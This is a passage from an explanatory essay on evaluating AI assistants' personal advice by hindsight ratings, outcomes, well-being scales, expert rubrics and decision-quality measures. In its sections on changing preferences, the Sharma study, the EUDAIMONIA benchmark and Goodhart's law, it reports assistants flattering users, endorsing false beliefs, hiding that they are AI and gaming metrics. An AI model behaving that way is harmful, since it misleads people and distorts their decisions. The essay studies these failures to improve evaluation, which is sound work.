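They then ran a study with 200 people recruited online. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

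| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

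Shopping is a favourable setting for hindsight, because a buyer can check whether a television has an 8K screen, and the researchers had told participants what to look for. Even so, hindsight was incomplete, because people who bought nothing received no further information. Someone whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable product would not have known to complain.

### Follow-ups after real use

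Later work has begun to ask people about advice they have used in their own lives. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks for a rating after a conversation with an AI model about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. It then looks for an email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. When it finds one, it shows the user the original conversation and asks for a second rating.

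Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Most ratings that changed went down. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, and accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3. One participant, a realtor, confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied. Another rated an answer more highly after reading several papers on the subject.

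The study had so few participants that only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and only barely. More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework, and an email does not prove that the user acted on the advice. The repeated surveys may also have affected participants, since one said they had made her more wary of the AI's flattery.

A larger trial at Google DeepMind compared personalized with generic advice, which BITE did not do. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a generic model, a model that remembered earlier conversations, or a model with a profile based on a survey. The 992 people in the analysis talked to their model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. At the end, neither personalized group reported significantly more or less regret than the generic group about what they had shared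 or decided.

This is weak evidence that personalized advice served them equally well. Someone who has decided to set limits with a parent will rarely know by the fifth day how the parent has reacted. The measure also combined regret about decisions with regret about sharing information, and someone can be glad of a chatbot's advice but wish they had told it less.

### Full information and new experiences

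In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel doubted that anyone could be informed enough to compare whole lives. To compare an Amish life with a life in a modern city, an ideal adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. But the experience of an Amish person who has known no other life depends partly on never having lived in the city, so an adviser who knows both lives cannot experience the Amish one in the same way.

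This is a serious problem for the view, examined in *On the limits of idealized values*, that a person's idealized attitudes make something valuable for that person. But an evaluator needs to assume only that people usually judge better with a relevant fact than without it. Lonnie, for example, can find out that he is dehydrated without comparing all possible lives. Most requests to an assistant depend on a few such facts.

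This reply is harder to defend for some decisions. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), uses the example of having a first child. People cannot know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about most. Asking parents does not solve the problem, because they judge by the values that parenthood gave them. A woman who has a child on an assistant's advice may later be very glad she did, but she might have been just as glad if she had never had children.

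Her joy in the child is a poor measure of the advice to have one, but her later verdict is still useful on narrower points. If she had asked about fertility treatment, she could say afterwards whether the assistant had prepared her for the cost, the side effects and the chance of failure.

### Good advice and bad luck

A user who follows good advice can still have a bad result. Suppose treatment A works for 90% of patients and treatment B for 70%, and everyone rates the assistant by whether they recover. Then 10% of the people advised to take A will rate the assistant badly, and 70% of those advised to take B will rate it well. The cause of a failure is also often unclear. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that job applications and business decisions depend on many factors, so a user may be unable to trace a failure to the assistant.

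Averaging removes much of the luck. Across thousands of similar patients, the assistant that recommends treatment A will get better ratings. Personalization makes averaging harder, because the more closely advice fits one person, the fewer other people receive the same advice in similar circumstances. In simulation, a developer can run the same advice many times and average the results. Developers can also tell users what the odds were when they took the advice and ask them to judge it by those odds, which is close to Harsanyi's idea of reasonable expectations.

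### Preferences that adapt

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to describe adaptive preferences, which form when people unknowingly reduce their wants to fit what they can get. A job seeker whose assistant steers him away from ambitious posts may say a year later that he never wanted one. He would then judge the assistant favourably because its advice had limited him.

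Even free choices can have a milder effect of this kind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. People often consult an assistant because they are undecided, so their later ratings will probably favour whatever it recommended.

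However, the job seeker may have changed his mind because he learned what senior posts involve and found that he would dislike them, rather than through adaptation. Elster suggested that the two can be told apart when the lost option returns, since people tend to reverse an adaptive preference but keep one based on experience. An evaluator could therefore offer the job seeker a realistic chance at an ambitious post before asking what he thinks of the advice.

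### When the assistant changes the preferences

The man who quarrelled with his sister is a harder case, because the assistant helped to change what he wants. RLHS does not solve this problem, since Liang and colleagues' mathematics allows the chatbot to change a user's beliefs but holds the user's preferences fixed.

Suppose the man begins by wanting to make peace. By that standard, he would give 7 out of 10 to an answer that explains his sister's side and 3 to one that flatters him. But the flattering answer makes him care more about being right, so a month later he gives it a 9. He would still have given the balanced answer a 7. An assistant trained on later ratings will learn to flatter him. Judging by his original preferences would prevent this, but it would penalize an assistant that had taught a selfish man to care about his sister's feelings.

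In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues formally modeled an AI that can influence what a person values, so the same event can score differently depending on which of the person's preferences are used to judge it. They compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each could either allow undesirable influence or make the AI impractically cautious. Kanwal and Tran have since proposed judging how preferences develop over time instead of relying on the preferences held at one moment. They propose that the person should endorse the changes on reflection, and that the changes should rest on sound information and be free of manipulation. But the person reflecting has already changed, so endorsement alone would not rule out Mary's kind of contentment.

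Real conversations suggest that users notice some of the harm an assistant does and miss some of it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had written or coached to partners, relatives or former partners, and many regretted it immediately. One said "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users acted on conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most went on believing them. In separate feedback data, conversations in which users took on false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Asking users about regret would therefore probably detect the harm from the messages but miss much of the harm from the false beliefs. However, Sharma and colleagues saw only what users said within a single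 conversation, so some users who kept their false beliefs may have had doubts later.

Whether personalization adds to this influence is uncertain. Over five days in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants came to find it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Personalization did not increase this shift, and people who used the personalized models ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than people who used the generic model. Five days may be too short for an assistant's memory of a user to make much difference.

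The evaluator could let the brother hear his sister's account before he rates the advice again. If he still thinks the assistant was right, a defender of the informed verdict has little reason to overrule him, unless similar men who received the balanced answer reach a different view after hearing the same account.

### A change of career

A hospital pharmacist might ask a personalized assistant whether to retrain as a chemistry teacher. It has notes that she finds her work repetitive and enjoys explaining things, so it encourages her and drafts a plan. She gives the advice five stars. A month into her training, she is exhausted and has learned that she will earn £9,000 a year less than before, which the assistant never mentioned. She now gives the advice two stars. Ten years later, she runs a science department and is glad she left the hospital. She gives the advice four stars, taking one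 off for the omission about pay.

Her verdict on the first day should count for little, because she didn't know about the salary. Her verdict a month later includes a fair complaint that the assistant didn't tell her about the pay. It could have, so the complaint is valid however well her career turns out. The later verdict also reflects her exhaustion, which is weaker evidence because it is temporary and she does not yet know what teaching will be like after the training.

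After ten years she knows the job well, but it has also shaped what she values, and she might have been just as content as a chief pharmacist. Her first school may have been unusually good, which the assistant could not have foreseen. Developers cannot wait ten years to score an assistant, so they would need an earlier measure that predicts the later verdict.

The verdict that should count most is the one she would have given on the first day if she had known the salary and had heard from teachers who stayed in the profession and teachers who left. Nobody collected this verdict, which is her informed preference in Harsanyi's sense, but the assistant could have come close to it by giving her that information before encouraging her. Her complaint about the pay suggests that she would have given fewer than five stars. Her rating ten years later shows that she is glad she moved, but she cannot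 know whether she is better off than similar pharmacists who stayed.

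## The case for results measured apart from the user's opinion

The pharmacist cannot tell whether retraining left her better off, but a researcher might find out whether the assistant's advice helps people like her. The researcher could take a few thousand pharmacists who are thinking of leaving their hospitals, randomly assign half to the personalized assistant and the rest to the generic one, and compare the two groups' incomes, health and moods five years later. A clear difference between groups that large would probably come from which assistant they used, even though no single pharmacist could detect it.

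The view behind this study is that an assistant should be scored on what happens to the people who use it. People ask about a pension, a rash or an exam because they want more money, clear skin or a pass. Their approval of the advice is at most a sign that they will get what they want, and where that sign is unreliable, the evaluator should measure the result. An outcome measure records what happened to the user without relying on the user's opinion of the assistant. A marked exam exposes mistakes that a student cannot see, a comparison group shows what would have happened otherwise, and flattering a patient does not help a broken wrist heal. But when a result takes five years to appear, the researcher still has to wait for it.

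Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue for a broader version of this view in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training assistants on immediate preferences with too little attention to later effects. In one study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI for a year became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually declined. The specialists could have given every session the top rating despite this decline. Measuring later behaviour is not enough either. Denton and colleagues point out that many recommender systems moved from counting clicks to counting how long people stay, which still doesn't measure how the product affects them.

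### Three accounts of a good life

Anyone measuring outcomes has to decide which outcomes matter. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as its example of something valuable only as a means, which would include a bigger pension. On this view, the user's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, is what ultimately matters. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* disputes that division but accepts that it is now standard.

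Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that Jeremy Bentham valued an experience by its intensity and duration. An hour of pain at −3 and four hours of pleasure at +1 would therefore add up to +1. This theory supports asking users several times a day how they feel.

On desire-based theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Some versions, such as Harsanyi's, count only the desires the person would have if well informed. These theories support writing down the user's goals at the start and checking later whether the user has reached them. For the man who quarrelled with his sister, the evaluator might check whether the two are speaking again.

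Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, health and friendship. Measures that suit this kind of theory include exam results, medical tests and records of how often someone sees friends.

The theories can disagree about a single user. A widower's chatbot might remember his stories and keep him so cheerful that he stops going to his chess club. His mood reports would improve, and a hedonist would count that as a success. A theorist whose list of goods includes friendship would say he had lost something. A desire theorist would need to know whether he wanted company or just to stop feeling lonely. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar difficulty for hedonism by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Many people say they would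 refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels.

Critics can fairly object that choosing a measure means taking a side in this dispute. Denton and colleagues accept that standards of well-being are plural and depend on culture. But the theories agree about many cases. If an assistant helped the widower recover from depression, he would feel better, get something he wanted, and be healthier. An evaluator can start with such results, and report mood and friendships separately when one improves and the other worsens.

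Measuring only outcomes everyone agrees on would leave out much of what personalization is for, because users have different goals. The goal-based measure suits them best because it measures results against each user's own goals. However, an assistant can raise its score by talking users into easier goals, so the evaluator should record the goals before the assistant can influence them.

### Scales that measure a life

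Psychologists measure how people's lives are going with questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 5 to 35. The statements are that their life is close to their ideal, its conditions are excellent, they are satisfied with it, they have got the important things they want, and they would change almost nothing if they could live it again.

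The PERMA Profiler, which Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published in 2016, has 23 questions with answers from 0 to 10. PERMA stands for five elements that the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed as a better subject for psychology than happiness: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Each element has three questions, such as how often the person feels joyful or loses track of time while doing something enjoyable. The other eight cover health, loneliness, negative emotions and overall happiness.

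Clinical scales are narrower. The PHQ-9, a common questionnaire for depression, lists nine symptoms, such as poor sleep, low mood and trouble concentrating. Patients mark how often each one has bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), which gives a total between 0 and 27.

In all three, people describe their own lives, and none of the questions mentions an assistant. The answers are still self-reports, but they aren't opinions of the assistant. The widower could give his chatbot five stars and still report that he often feels lonely.

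The scales have two limits as measures of an assistant. First, life satisfaction depends on work, health, marriage and much else, so a good answer about a tax form will not change it. The scales therefore suit months of use better than single conversations. Second, scores can rise through adaptive preferences, as with the job seeker who gave up on ambitious posts. Suppose he first gives 3 to the statement about his ideal life, 3 to the one about having got the important things, and 14 points in all to the other three, for a total of 20. A year later he has the same job and pay but no longer wants a senior post. He now gives 5 to each of the first two statements, and his total rises to 24. Exam marks and bank balances do not have this problem, because wanting less does not change them.

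### A mode trained for long-term well-being

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer at least one assistant mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Users could switch it on for conversations about relationships, habits and hard decisions. For coding or summarizing, they consider immediate preference a reasonable target.

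Their design covers when to measure well-being, whose well-being counts, and how the assistant should behave. For the man who quarrelled with his sister, ordinary training measures his approval at the end of a reply, whereas the new mode would measure whether he regretted the advice weeks later or made progress towards a goal. Ordinary training also does not account for effects on his sister, so Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people. They would also check whether the assistant challenges some groups of users and flatters others. Finally, he would choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what he asks, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with him, or a coach that challenges him. A coach that disagreed would give a short reason based on his own goals or on evidence, and he could overrule it.

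Regret is a judgment the user makes later, and the assistant may have shaped it. Progress towards a goal the user set beforehand is better evidence. So are the life satisfaction and PERMA scales, which Anderson and colleagues recommend for studies of groups of users.

They also describe how a developer could train such a mode. In their example, someone keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may be true. After weeks of it, though, the user has put off an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single reply would reveal this. Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

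1. Score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty or to consider the other person's point of view.
2. Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards along the way.
3. Compare whole courses of conversation and prefer those that end in less regret or greater clarity.

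The first signal can be used immediately, but researchers would have to show that the behaviour leads to real benefits. The second needs records of how earlier conversations turned out, and somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as good. The third resembles the hindsight training that Liang and colleagues simulated, except that the developer has to wait for real consequences.

Anderson and colleagues reply to four alternative views. Some people would keep training on general preferences because it produces assistants that most users find pleasant. Anderson and colleagues reply that an optional mode leaves that default in place. Others would keep the model's training as it is and fix the problem in the interface, with role buttons and warnings. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval would keep working against such an interface. The other two views are objections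 about privacy and paternalism, and both apply to outcome measurement in general.

### Intrusive follow-up

To find out whether advice on drinking worked, somebody has to learn how much the user drinks now. Follow-up on debts or a marriage is just as personal, and the browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested had to search people's email to find out when to ask. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement must protect privacy and want follow-up to be voluntary and minimal. They add that companies already train on engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

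The comparison with engagement only partly answers the objection, because a depression score reveals much more about someone than a record of their logins. A better answer is that evaluation does not require data on everyone. The university learned which tutor taught more by testing 200 students, and a developer could likewise follow a few thousand paid volunteers without collecting this data from other users. But volunteers may differ from other users. Someone hiding a gambling problem, for example, is unlikely to sign up. Training on outcomes would also require far more data than testing with them.

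Even with willing volunteers, researchers have difficulty tracing a result to an assistant. Denton and colleagues note that users meet AI alongside many other influences, and that long-term evidence usually arrives after developers have built the model. Random assignment accounts for the other influences but doesn't shorten the delay, so developers look for a surrogate, an early measure that can stand in for the later result.

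### Who chooses to have a coach

Measuring outcomes doesn't interfere with anyone, but training on them changes the advice people get. If a company decides its users should drink less, its assistant may start pressing a man to cut back when he asked only for a wine to go with fish. Anderson and colleagues would prevent this by letting users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to audit what each mode is for.

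Making the mode optional answers much of the charge of paternalism but limits how much good the mode can do. The brother wants an ally and has no reason to switch on a coach. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the ICML paper, had 148 undergraduates rank three chatbots for advice on personal well-being: a structured coach, a warm friend, and an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT. Only a minority preferred the coach, whether they trusted AI a lot or a little. The students chose from short descriptions, and people with a particular problem might choose differently. Still, if few people pick the coach, most users will stay with an assistant trained for their approval.

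A user can set the goal and leave the measuring to someone else, as a saver does with a pension. If a woman wants to drink less, counting her drinks would be enough to measure success. This works less well for people who have not decided what they want.

### Experts in place of results

Because results take so long to appear, many evaluators ask a professional, or an AI model with a rubric, to judge the answer right away. A rubric is a written list of what a good answer should contain or avoid. This supplies the expertise that users lack and avoids the wait, but the judge's score is only a prediction of the result.

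Kumar and colleagues compared AI advice with advice from Reddit. They took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the top-voted reply, another highly ranked reply, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, personnel staff, fitness coaches and counsellors. Without knowing who had written what, they ranked both AI answers above both human ones on average, and the gap grew when they had to imagine the person following the advice for months.

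A smaller check used 20 newer posts, which GPT-4o could not have seen in training. Three of the researchers rated the replies from 1 to 7. On average, GPT-4o's replies scored higher than the top Reddit replies for likely effectiveness (5.98 against 4.73), but also for putting pleasing the person ahead of objective guidance (5.03 against 3.45).

The judges' forecasts also depended on the question. In a second experiment, 49 judges compared human and GPT-4o replies that an AI had edited. They favoured human advice that the AI had improved by itself when asked which reply was best overall, but ranked GPT-4o's advice with the same kind of editing first when asked which would do the most good over several months. Neither ranking shows who became more disciplined, because nobody followed up the people who wrote the posts. The judges read only a post and some replies, much as a user would, and may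 have responded to the same polish a user would.

### Judges who know the user's circumstances

Professionals usually ask about a client's circumstances before they advise. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested in *Safe for Whom?* how much an AI judge's safety score depends on knowing the user's circumstances. They put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying who was asking. The judge, o3, then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a general reader and then for particular people. Professionals in health care and finance had written the profiles of these people, some of whom were comfortable while others had several serious problems at once.

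| Average safety score for GPT-5's answers | Money | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge knows nothing about the user | 5.04 | 5.08 |
| User with low vulnerability | 5.76 | 5.36 |
| User with medium vulnerability | 4.90 | 4.54 |
| User with high vulnerability | 3.22 | 3.03 |

The other two models showed the same pattern for highly vulnerable users, with answers scoring about two points lower once the judge had read the users' profiles. One profile described a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. She asked how to lose weight without a gym, and the answer told her to weigh herself every week, measure her waist and eat a little less. This advice is sensible for most people but dangerous for her, and the answer warned about eating disorders only at the end.

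A second case is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance, and the answer suggested putting it in a savings account while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues point out that he would lose money, because the card charges far more interest than the account pays. But the answer's next step was to pay off credit cards.

Part of the two-point drop may also come from the judge's instructions, which allowed it to subtract a point for users with many problems and add one for users with strong resources. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts, and they advise caution about the exact figures. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because the anorexia case shows without any scoring that one answer can suit most people and endanger a few.

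In a second experiment, the questions included up to five facts about the user. For Claude Sonnet 4 and highly vulnerable users, the gap between the informed and uninformed scores fell from 1.74 points to 0.89 for money questions and from 2.22 to 1.44 for health questions. This is modest evidence that an assistant gives safer advice when it knows more about the person. But the people in the profiles are invented and nobody acted on the advice, so the scores are an AI model's estimates of harm. Real users might ignore a bad suggestion or check it with a doctor.

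### Rules for how an assistant should behave

Rubrics can also cover how an assistant behaves towards the user. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, wrote a code of conduct for chatbots after consulting more than 30 psychologists, safety staff at AI companies, and lawyers in cases where young users had come to harm. Under the code, an assistant should not pose as human, manufacture intimacy or prolong a conversation beyond what the user needs. An informed adult can set these defaults aside, for example by asking for role play, but the experts still decide what counts as a fault.

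The benchmark tests nine rules with 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 come directly from real ChatGPT conversations and 647 are rewritten versions of others. Each message has a list of rules that a reply might break, which makes 3,147 checks in all. An AI judge reads one reply per message and decides which of the listed rules it breaks.

Grok-4.7 did best of the 26 models, breaking the rules in 13.8% of checks. GPT-6 Astra broke them in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok-4.7 on a general capability index. Nineteen months earlier, Grok-3 had failed 67.3% of checks. The most common faults across all the models included flattering users, taking the place of human company, and not mentioning that they were AIs when users seemed to treat them as people. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks for that last fault.

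Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led older models to break a rule, so these percentages do not measure how often the models misbehave in everyday use. The percentages also do not measure harm. Huang and colleagues describe the forbidden behaviours as precursors of harm and state that measuring harm itself would mean observing users over time. Their evidence linking these behaviours to harm comes from court cases and from research on how flattery and self-disclosure create attachment between people. It is reasonable evidence that the rules matter, but it does not show whether a lonely person is better off with an assistant that breaks 14% of them than with one that breaks 29%.

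### Improving the score without helping the user

Any measure becomes less reliable once developers aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the usual statistics exam is a good sign of what students can do, and the university announces that it will buy whichever tutor produces the biggest learning gain. A company then builds a tutor that raises exam marks by drilling students on old papers. Its students gain 25 points on the exam, compared with 18 for the generic tutor's students, but they gain only 8 points when given unfamiliar data to analyse, compared with 15.

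EUDAIMONIA partly tests for this. Huang and colleagues published the opening messages in May 2026, and four of the models came out that September, so their developers could have trained on them. The researchers had withheld 229 longer conversations, and on these Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest rates, at 20.1% and 24.0% of checks. This suggests that the two models had not merely learned the published messages. But the withheld conversations test the same rules as the public ones. A model can learn to stop writing "we humans" and hold back compliments without becoming more useful to a lonely person, and a curt, useless reply would pass most of the checks.

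Results in people's lives are harder to fake than a rubric score, although an assistant trained on those results could still find shortcuts. If the university counted only the students who sat the final exam, a tutor could raise its average by encouraging the weakest to drop the course, so the university would have to count everyone who started.

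## The case for judging the quality of the user's decisions

The researcher who compares the pharmacists' incomes, health and moods has to wait five years for her answer. But in the week they decide, she could already test whether each of them knows what teaching pays, ask what they want from a job, and check whether the job they chose offers it. On this view, an assistant succeeds if its users make well-informed choices that fit what matters to them, even if some of those choices turn out badly.

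The user still sets the goals, but a test of her knowledge replaces her own impression that she understands the facts. The methods come from medicine. In *Policy support for patient-centered care*, Sepucha, Fowler and Mulley (2004) called for measurable improvements in decision quality, meaning how well informed a choice is and how well it fits what matters to the person choosing.

### Choices that depend on the patient's values

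Some medical choices have one best answer. A patient with bacterial meningitis needs antibiotics at once, and her preferences are almost irrelevant. But someone with severe arthritis of the knee can have the joint replaced or carry on with exercise, physiotherapy and painkillers. Replacement usually relieves the pain, though it requires major surgery and months of recovery. Two patients with the same X-ray can reasonably choose differently if one longs to go hiking again and the other dreads the operation.

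For choices like the one about the knee, many doctors recommend shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient decide together. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) describes three stages. The doctor first explains that there is a choice and that the best option depends on the patient's priorities. They then go through the risks and benefits of each option, and finally the patient decides or asks for a recommendation. Medical knowledge still rules out bad options. Fowler, Levin and Sepucha argue in *Informing And Involving Patients To Improve The Quality Of Medical Decisions* (2011) that good care must be both medically appropriate and wanted by informed patients.

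Questions to an assistant divide the same way. An evaluator should not score the answer to the photographer's tax question by how well it fits his values, or mark the saver's choice of pension wrong because an expert would have taken more risk.

### Preference misdiagnosis

Doctors can get the disease right and the patient wrong. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, write the usual view of treatment as T = f(D), meaning that the right treatment depends only on the diagnosis. They replace it with

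T = f(D_M, D_P)

where D_M is the medical diagnosis and D_P is the preference diagnosis, the doctor's inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. This is close to Harsanyi's informed preference, with a doctor trying to work it out during an appointment.

Their example of a preference misdiagnosis is Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer. Her surgeon insists on a mastectomy, and it goes well. Then she talks to a friend of the same age who chose hormone therapy, expecting to die of something else before the cancer did much harm. Susan realizes she would have chosen the same. She tells nobody, so the surgeon never finds out, whereas removing a healthy breast because of a mixed-up biopsy would have led to an inquiry.

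Mulley and colleagues cite research in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients gave top priority to keeping the breast, when only 7% did. Patients also choose differently once they know more. In a Toronto trial of a decision aid for heart disease, 58% of patients who used the aid preferred surgery, compared with 75% of those who did not. This suggests that many patients had been choosing without facts that mattered to them, though it does not show that each choice made with the aid was better. Mulley received royalties from a distributor of decision aids.

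An assistant makes a preference diagnosis whenever it tailors a recommendation. It reads in its notes that the pharmacist finds her work repetitive and infers that she would want to teach. If the inference is wrong, she may never discover it, and the developer is even less likely than Susan's surgeon to hear about the mistake.

### Scoring a decision about a knee

Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011), in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, tested a questionnaire that separately scores patients' knowledge and how well their choice matches their values. The knowledge part has eight questions. Respondents say, for example, how many out of 100 people who have a joint replaced will have less pain when walking (more than 75) and how many will have a serious complication within three months (fewer than five). The score is the percentage of correct answers,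 with "not sure" counted as wrong. The 382 patients, who had faced the decision in the previous two years, averaged 61%, while doctors and nurses who treated such patients averaged 78%.

For the match, patients rated seven goals from 0 to 10, including relieving pain, not being limited in what they could do, and avoiding surgery. Sepucha and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicted each patient's chance of having had surgery from these ratings and whether the problem was a hip or a knee. Each extra point for not being limited multiplied the odds of surgery by 1.58, while each extra point for avoiding surgery multiplied them by 0.81. A patient's treatment "matched" if the predicted chance was above 50% and the patient had surgery, or if it was 50% or below and the patient did not.

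By this measure, 73% of patients had a treatment that matched their goals. That is only 11 points better than a model that predicted surgery for everyone, since 62% of the patients had surgery. The model also learns what fits from the treatments that patients with similar goals received. If surgeons routinely operated on people who would rather have waited, surgery would count as a match for those people. And most patients rated their goals about a year after deciding, by which time someone whose new knee worked well may have forgotten how much she wanted to avoid the operation.

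Still, the score was related to how patients felt about their choice. Of those whose treatment matched, 68% would definitely make the same decision again, compared with 52% of the others.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Several better-known questionnaires instead measure how informed patients feel. In the Decisional Conflict Scale, for example, patients rate how strongly they agree that they understand the options, and that they are clear about which benefits and harms matter most to them. The pharmacist could agree strongly with both statements without knowing about the pay cut. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) therefore separates the decision-making process, which includes feeling informed, from decision quality, which requires a test of knowledge.

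Patients complete the Decision Regret Scale after choosing a treatment, reporting whether they regret the choice or would make it again. Their answers can reflect how the treatment went as much as how they chose it.

Questionnaires about the consultation measure something different. CollaboRATE, for example, has three questions, which Smith (2014) reproduces in *Patients harmed by misdiagnosed preferences*. Patients rate how much effort went into helping them understand their health issues, listening to what matters to them, and including what matters to them in the next steps. A kind and patient surgeon could get the top score and still leave someone believing that the operation has no risks, and a chatbot could do this even more easily.

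### What decision aids change

A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options with their benefits and harms and helps patients work out what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combined 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and covered 71 different decisions. Its main comparisons with usual care were:

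| Measure | Trials | Participants | Effect of the decision aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 107 | 25,492 | 11.9 points higher |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 25 | 7,796 | 1.94 times as many people |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 21 | 9,377 | 1.75 times as many people |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 58 | 12,104 | 10.0 points lower |
| Regret, out of 100 | 22 | 3,707 | No significant difference |

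The reviewers rated the evidence on informed, value-matched choice as moderately certain and the rest as highly certain. Anyone who judged decision aids by regret alone would conclude they make no difference, even though patients who used them knew more and probably chose better. Regret may not have differed because people seldom regret missing an option they have never heard of. Susan had no regret about hormone therapy until her friend mentioned it. The five-day trial at Google DeepMind found no difference in regret between personalized and generic advice, but it could have missed a difference in decision quality for the same reason.

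Decision aids do not always help. In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 Danish surgeons either to use an aid during consultations about hip and knee arthritis or to consult as usual. They counted a decision as good if the patient scored above 60% on knowledge and received their preferred treatment. Among 581 patients, 43% made good decisions with the aid and 44% without it.

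The surgeons with the aid scheduled 62% of their patients for surgery, compared with 84% for the other surgeons. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the patients, but even a real fall in surgery would not prove that decisions had improved. The aid may have failed because patients saw it only during the appointment. In an earlier trial by Sepucha and colleagues, patients who took a video and booklet home scored 68% on knowledge, compared with 54% for those who had only the hospital's standard booklet.

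### An invented example: 400 pharmacists

An evaluator could score an assistant in much the same way. Suppose 400 hospital pharmacists want advice on whether to retrain as chemistry teachers, and a researcher randomly gives half of them the personalized assistant and half the generic one. Once they have decided, she does the following:

1. She asks five factual questions, about a new teacher's pay, the length of the training, working hours in term time, how many new teachers leave within five years, and how hard it is to return to pharmacy. Four correct answers count as informed.
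2. She asks each pharmacist to rate the importance of pay, varied work and free evenings from 0 to 10.
3. She calculates how well each job fits those ratings, and compares the result with the pharmacist's choice.

She scores each job using surveys of people who do it. Hospital pharmacy gets 8 out of 10 for pay, 4 for variety and 7 for evenings, and teaching gets 5, 8 and 3. To calculate a job's fit, she multiplies each score by the importance rating for that point and adds the results.

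The pharmacist whose assistant never mentioned the pay cut gets two of the five questions right, or 40%. She rates pay at 5, variety at 9 and evenings at 4:

fit of the hospital job = 5 × 8 + 9 × 4 + 4 × 7 = 104

fit of teaching = 5 × 5 + 9 × 8 + 4 × 3 = 109

She has chosen teaching, which fits her ratings better, but her decision does not count as good because she is not informed. When the researcher tells her that she will earn £9,000 a year less, she raises the importance of pay to 7. The hospital job now scores 120 and teaching 119. Her first ratings were a poor guide because she gave them without knowing the difference in pay.

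The results for all 400 might look like this:

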